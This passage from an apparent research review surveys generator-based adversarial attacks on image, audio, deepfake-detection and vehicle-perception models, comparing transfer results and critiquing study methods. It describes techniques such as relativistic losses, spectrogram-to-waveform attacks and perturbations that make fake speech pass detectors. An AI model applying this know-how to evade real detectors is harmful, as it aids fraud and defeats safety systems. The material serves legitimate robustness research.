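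Removing the discriminator didn't consistently make training steadier. The deviation rose on GenComm and fell on UniTrans, but three runs are too few to measure a deviation well. If results are normally distributed, an observed deviation of 0.049 is compatible with a true value from about 0.03 to 0.3. The discriminator also had a small weight, so this is a poor test of GANs in which it has more influence.

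None of these attack papers isolates the effect of self-attention or residual blocks on training stability. HetPoison's U-Net has residual blocks and no self-attention in every version. The closest test removes Semantic Gambit's self-attention stage, but it uses one fixed seed, so it can't show whether the stage made training more reliable.

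## Attacks on unseen models, datasets and representations

A generator can train smoothly and fool its victim model nearly every time, but still fail against another model. Transfer therefore needs separate tests. Some change only the victim, as in the black-box test of Xie and colleagues' UAPG. Others also change the data, for instance by training a generator on paintings and attacking photographs, or the representation, for instance by altering a spectrogram and attacking a model that takes waveforms.

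### Training on paintings, attacking photographs

In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019) asked whether a generator has to train on the kind of image it will later alter. They trained separate copies of a ResNet style-transfer generator on about 80,000 paintings, 50,000 comics, 10,000 chest X-rays and ImageNet's 1.2 million training photographs, then used each copy to alter ImageNet's validation photographs. Each generator redraws the whole image, and a final step limits the change in each pixel value to at most ε.

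Their main change was to the loss. Ordinary cross-entropy uses only the surrogate's logits for the altered image, a′. The "relativistic" loss first subtracts the logits for the clean image, a:

L = −log(exp(a′_y − a_y) / Σ_k exp(a′_k − a_k)).

Here y is the original class, which can be the surrogate's prediction, so the paintings need no labels. The generator learns to increase L.

Suppose the clean logits are 5, 2 and 1, the altered ones are 3, 2.5 and 1, and the first class is the original. Cross-entropy on the altered logits gives that class a probability of 0.57 and a gradient of size 0.43 on its logit. Subtracting the clean logits from the altered ones gives −2, 0.5 and 0, and cross-entropy on these differences gives the class a probability of only 0.05 and a gradient of size 0.95. The two gradients differ most at the start of training, when the surrogate is still confident and the gradient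 from ordinary cross-entropy is close to zero.

Naseer and colleagues attribute the better transfer partly to these larger gradients. However, they trained with Adam, an optimiser that largely cancels the effect of the gradient's overall size, so the benefit may come instead from giving more weight to images on which the surrogate is still confident. With the same generator, surrogate and paintings, the relativistic loss raised the fooling rate on four unseen classifiers by 7 to 9 percentage points.

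The table shows fooling rates when each pixel value could change by up to 10 out of 255.

| Surrogate | Training images | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Paintings | 99.58% | 98.97% | 47.90% |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 99.75% | 99.44% | 52.64% |
| ResNet-152 | Paintings | 86.95% | 85.88% | 98.03% |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 95.40% | 93.26% | 99.02% |

Paintings worked almost as well as photographs, but the choice of surrogate made a large difference. A generator trained against VGG-16 fooled the closely related VGG-19 nearly every time but ResNet-152 only about half the time.

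The paper's abstract reports success rates of about 99% for generators trained on paintings, cartoons or medical images, but these results used ImageNet classifiers as surrogates, so the attacker still had a model for the victim's task. A harder test used ChexNet, a network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays, as the surrogate. At the same perturbation budget, the average fooling rate across three ImageNet classifiers was 38% for generators trained on comics, 36% for those trained on paintings and 28% for those trained on X-rays, compared with 20% for random noise. When pixel values could change by up to 32, the X-ray generator fooled VGG-19 88% of the time, but random noise of that size did so 61% of the time.

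Longer training made the examples more effective against an ordinary classifier but less effective against its adversarially trained version. Smoothing the output of the paintings generator had the reverse effect. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16, smoothing raised average success on three adversarially trained classifiers from 70% to 82% and slightly lowered success on three ordinary unseen ones. A single transfer score can therefore hide a trade-off between success on ordinary classifiers and success on defended ones.

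### Seven attacks under one protocol

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared newer attacks under a common protocol. They used 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, let each pixel value change by up to 16 out of 255 and counted any wrong label as a success. They tested the attacks on four convolutional classifiers, four Transformers and five defences, including adversarial training and networks that clean the image first. The table gives means calculated from their results for seven attacks they class as generation-based.

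| Attack | What it optimises | ResNet-50 | Three other convolutional models | Four Transformers | Five defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | Distance between clean and altered features | 99.6% | 99.0% | 78.9% | 52.7% |
| CDTP | Relativistic loss | 97.1% | 97.8% | 60.8% | 54.3% |
| dSVA | Distance between self-supervised features | 68.0% | 90.0% | 53.0% | 42.1% |
| GE-AdvGAN | Attack with gradients edited across frequencies | 68.1% | 86.7% | 23.8% | 51.2% |
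| ADA | Classification loss plus shifted, varied attention maps | 71.7% | 82.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% |
| DiffAttack | Latents of a diffusion model | 92.3% | 49.9% | 41.7% | 43.6% |
| FAP | Selected frequency components | 87.0% | 59.4% | 26.9% | 36.8% |

CDTP is the attack by Naseer and colleagues. DiffAttack and FAP, in the last two rows, don't quite fit the category. Wang and colleagues define it by the use of a trained generator, but they describe these two attacks as optimising the image or perturbation.

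LTP and CDTP were almost equal on convolutional classifiers, but LTP was 18 points ahead on Transformers. It had no such advantage against the defences. LTP trains the generator to increase the difference between a classifier's feature maps for the clean and altered images, without targeting the final label. Attacks on features may transfer better because classifiers that differ in their last layers can still rely on similar edges, textures and shapes.

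The scores against defences overstate how well the attacks work. All seven attacks scored between 38% and 46% against the adversarially trained classifier, but so did plain iterative FGSM, which transferred poorly to most other models. That classifier probably misclassifies many of the clean photographs.

It is also unclear which surrogate each generator was trained against. ResNet-50 is the benchmark's default, but the results for generation-based attacks don't list a surrogate. GE-AdvGAN and ADA fooled each of the other three convolutional models more often than they fooled ResNet-50, which would be odd if they had been trained against it.

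The surrogate could easily explain gaps of this size. MI-FGSM, the benchmark's standard iterative attack, averaged 38.3% over all 13 victims. DRA, which first fine-tunes the surrogate to bring its gradients closer to those of the data distribution, averaged 86.4%. The best generation-based attack, LTP, averaged 75.1%.

### One backbone with several losses

Wu, Tan and colleagues (2025) made a more controlled comparison in *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*. They gave their attack, dSVA, the same ResNet generator as two earlier attacks, BIA and CDA (another name for the method of Naseer and colleagues). Differences between the three therefore come from the loss, the surrogate and the training settings, not the generator architecture.

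dSVA uses two Vision Transformers that learned from photographs without labels. DINO learned by comparing images, which favours overall shape, and MAE learned by filling in hidden patches, which favours local texture. The loss takes the keys from one of DINO's self-attention layers and the queries from one of MAE's. It gives more weight to the patches that each model attends to, then lowers the cosine similarity between the clean and altered versions. Self-attention thus shapes the training signal even though the generator itself is a ResNet.

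The table shows mean fooling rates at a budget of 10 out of 255, calculated from the results for individual victims.

| Attack | Surrogate | Six convolutional models | Five Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDA | ResNet-152 | 80.5% | 20.1% |
| CDA | DenseNet-169 | 85.9% | 41.0% |
| CDA | ViT-B/16, trained with labels | 84.7% | 63.6% |
| BIA | ResNet-152 | 80.5% | 25.1% |
| BIA | ViT-B/16, trained with labels | 34.5% | 13.2% |
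| dSVA | DINO | 78.8% | 45.9% |
| dSVA | MAE | 83.4% | 48.1% |
| dSVA | DINO and MAE | 91.7% | 63.6% |

Replacing ResNet-152 with a Transformer as the surrogate more than tripled CDA's success on unseen Transformers. The same change roughly halved BIA's success, so how well a surrogate works may depend on the loss.

The case for self-supervised features is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When trained against both DINO and MAE, dSVA beat the Transformer version of CDA by seven points on convolutional models and tied with it on Transformers. When trained against only one of them, dSVA did worse than that version of CDA on both groups. The gain may therefore come from training against two models instead of one. Training CDA against two supervised Transformers would test this.

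dSVA also did less well in the later benchmark. Its success on ResNet-50 was 81.7% in the tests by Wu and colleagues and 68.0% in those by Wang and colleagues, who allowed larger changes. Both groups used 1,000 photographs from the same competition dataset, so the cause is more likely to be the retrained generator or a different version of the victim. Either way, gaps of a few points between attacks from different papers are weak evidence.

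The benchmark doesn't describe the backbones of the other attacks, so it is less certain that LTP's loss explains its lead. But three attacks with the same generator design range from 13.2% to 63.6% on unseen Transformers, a far wider spread than the five-point gap between U-Net and ResNet generators on unseen classifiers in Phan and colleagues' test.

### From a spectrogram to a waveform

On audio, the attacker may work on a different representation from the one the victim receives. Koerich, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, tested this on the GTZAN music clips. They trained one classifier on spectrograms and another on waveforms, then made the perturbations in four steps:

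1. Turn a five-second segment into a spectrogram and store its phase separately.
2. Alter the spectrogram to fool the spectrogram classifier, using FGSM or BIM.
3. Combine the altered spectrogram with the stored phase and rebuild the waveform.
4. Give the waveform to the other classifier.

The victim model and its representation change, while the dataset and task stay the same. The study shows that perturbations can transfer between representations, but it used no trained generator, so it does not show that a generator's perturbations would transfer too.

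| Sound | Accuracy of spectrogram classifier | Accuracy of waveform classifier | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.64% | 77.99% | – |
| Rebuilt without an attack | – | 78.29% | Over 90 dB |
| FGSM | 16.76% | 27.91% | 14.62 dB |
| BIM | 9.89% | 33.35% | 20.19 dB |

Rebuilding the sound can weaken a perturbation in two ways. The first is through the overlap between windows. Here each window has 512 samples and starts 256 samples after the last, so most samples belong to two windows. If the altered spectrogram raises a sample by 0.02 in one window and lowers it by 0.02 in the next, averaging the two equally cancels the change. The rebuilt sound then has a different spectrogram from the one the attacker designed.

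The second problem is phase. With the original phase, reconstruction was almost perfect, as the second row shows. A mel spectrogram is harder to reverse because it merges 257 frequencies into 64 bands. For mel spectrograms, Koerich and colleagues had to estimate the phase with the Griffin-Lim algorithm, which repeatedly converts a guess to sound and back while restoring the wanted energy at each frequency. Even without an attack, the resulting audio had an SNR of only 8.71 dB, which they considered too noisy to test on the waveform classifier. The successful transfer therefore depended on keeping the original phase.

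BIM lowered the spectrogram classifier's accuracy more than FGSM did, but lowered the waveform classifier's accuracy less. This weaker effect may be because BIM fitted its perturbation too closely to the spectrogram classifier, or because the perturbation was 5.6 dB quieter than FGSM's. There was no test of random noise at the same loudness, so some of the drop in accuracy could be due to noise alone. Four listeners heard differences in the pairs they compared, mostly as slight background noise.

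The two representations may also be more similar than they seem, because the waveform classifier's first layer is a fixed bank of 32 filters that splits sound into frequency bands, much as a spectrogram does. A waveform model that learned its own first layer might have been harder to fool.

### A sparse attack on emotion recognition

Most tests of trained audio generators are simpler and change only the victim model. In *STAA-Net*, Chang, Ren and colleagues (2024) attacked models that recognise emotions in speech. Their generator is a Wave-U-Net with one encoder and two decoders. One decoder sets the size of the change at each sample, and the other sets a mask of zeros and ones that decides which samples change. SSED uses a similar mask, but its values can be anything from 0 to 1.

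Rounding passes back no useful gradient, so the generator rounds the mask only about half the time during training, and a loss term pulls the unrounded values towards 0 or 1. Other loss terms reward wrong answers, small changes and few altered samples.

The surrogates were Emo18, a small network with 1.3 million parameters, and wav2vec 2.0, with 90 million. Two other models, the small Zhao19 and the large WavLM, served only as victims. The table shows untargeted attack success on the test set of DEMoS, an Italian emotional speech dataset with seven classes. In each row, the three models other than the surrogate are unseen.

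| Surrogate | Attack | Emo18 | Zhao19 | wav2vec 2.0 | WavLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emo18 | PGD | 67.78% | 52.65% | 27.66% | 12.60% |
| Emo18 | STAA-Net | 78.50% | 53.63% | 41.29% | 28.39% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | PGD | 74.19% | 65.12% | 99.05% | 33.55% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | STAA-Net | 78.07% | 82.41% | 76.09% | 52.09% |

PGD fooled the surrogate, wav2vec 2.0, almost every time, but STAA-Net did better on all three unseen models. STAA-Net also did better on every unseen model on the test part of IEMOCAP, a set of English recordings, although Chang and colleagues trained new generators and victim models for that dataset. These results support the idea that a generator trained on many recordings learns patterns that transfer better than a perturbation fitted to one. However, Chang and colleagues ran PGD on a limited number of samples and for only 20 steps, which may have weakened it.

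The transfer rates also differed widely between validation and test recordings. With Emo18 as the surrogate, STAA-Net's success rate on Zhao19 was 84.95% on validation and 53.63% on test. An ablation removed the second decoder, so the attack altered every sample. Against wav2vec 2.0, this cut the success rate from 33.76% to 11.70% on validation but raised it from 41.29% to 53.29% on test, so it is hard to tell whether sparsity helps or hurts transfer.

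Sparsity also makes loudness harder to compare. Chang and colleagues compute SNR from the largest value in each signal instead of the average power, so their figure of about 17 dB isn't comparable with most others. A perturbation that changes 6.25% of the samples by a fixed amount has a sixteenth of the average power of one that changes every sample by that amount. Its usual SNR would be 12 dB higher, but its peak-based SNR would be the same.

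### Making fake speech pass as real

In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection*, Farooq, Khan and colleagues (2025) trained a generator to alter synthetic speech so that detectors accept it as real. The network is a stack of convolutions with up to 256 channels and no downsampling. A residual connection adds the original recording to the output, much as in Li and colleagues' five-layer attacker. The loss combines the outputs of a discriminator and frozen surrogate detectors with a penalty on the size of the change and a term that keeps the transcript close in meaning to the original.

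The table shows detector accuracy before and after the attack. The surrogates were trained on ASVspoof2019, a standard set of real and fake speech. The other two datasets tested whether the attack generalised.

| Detector | Role | ASVspoof2019 | In-the-Wild | WaveFake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Res-TSSDNet | Surrogate | 98.46% → 26.33% | 95.46% → 0.38% | 97.46% → 0.42% |
| Inc-TSSDNet | Unclear | 94.46% → 77.95% | 97.93% → 43.86% | 96.39% → 84.61% |
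| MS-ResNet | Unclear | 94.67% → 84.48% | 94.75% → 90.46% | 99.06% → 89.20% |
| ResNet | Unclear | 99.14% → 85.91% | 98.15% → 62.88% | 99.68% → 63.54% |
| RawNet2 | Unseen | 95.83% → 91.88% | 87.70% → 63.96% | 94.62% → 78.76% |

The paper contradicts itself about the roles of three models. It names Res-TSSDNet and MS-ResNet as the final surrogates, but later says that Res-TSSDNet and Inc-TSSDNet were used in training and that MS-ResNet was an unseen victim. It also lists ResNet among the initial surrogates. RawNet2 is the only black-box victim that never appears as a surrogate, so it is the cleanest test of transfer.

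RawNet2's accuracy fell by about 4 points on ASVspoof2019, compared with 72 points for Res-TSSDNet, so the attack barely transferred when only the victim changed. RawNet2 lost 24 points on In-the-Wild and 16 on WaveFake, where both the victim and the data changed. Its lower accuracy on unaltered recordings from In-the-Wild suggests that it was already more vulnerable there. A test with random noise of the same size would have shown how much of the loss came from the attack.

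Adding surrogates is a common way to improve transfer, but the evidence for it here is mixed. Farooq and colleagues compared two and three surrogates at four settings of a loss weight. Detector accuracy was 12 points lower with the third surrogate at one setting and 4 points lower at another, but slightly higher at the other two, including the one they chose. The generator learned to fool the second surrogate much less well than it learned to fool Res-TSSDNet, whichever model was used as the second.

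### Between cameras and lidar

HetPoison, the attack on connected cars, comes closest to transferring one trained generator between kinds of signal. Wang and colleagues trained generators against one perception system and used them against others. In some systems the malicious participant shares camera features, and in another it shares features from lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Some of these tests therefore change the sensor as well as the system under attack.

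Some generators transferred well, but none trained on another system worked against CodeFilling, perhaps because its codebook removes perturbations that weren't designed to change which entries are chosen. Training one generator against both HEAL and STAMP lowered UniTrans's average precision only to 0.603, between the results of training against each alone, while a generator trained on UniTrans itself lowered it to about 0.13. Wang and colleagues left GenComm out of these tests because its messages have a different shape.

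The generators could be transferred between camera and lidar data because the systems had already converted both into feature maps with 128 numbers per cell. Photographs and waveforms don't share a format like this, and none of these studies used one trained generator on both images and sound.
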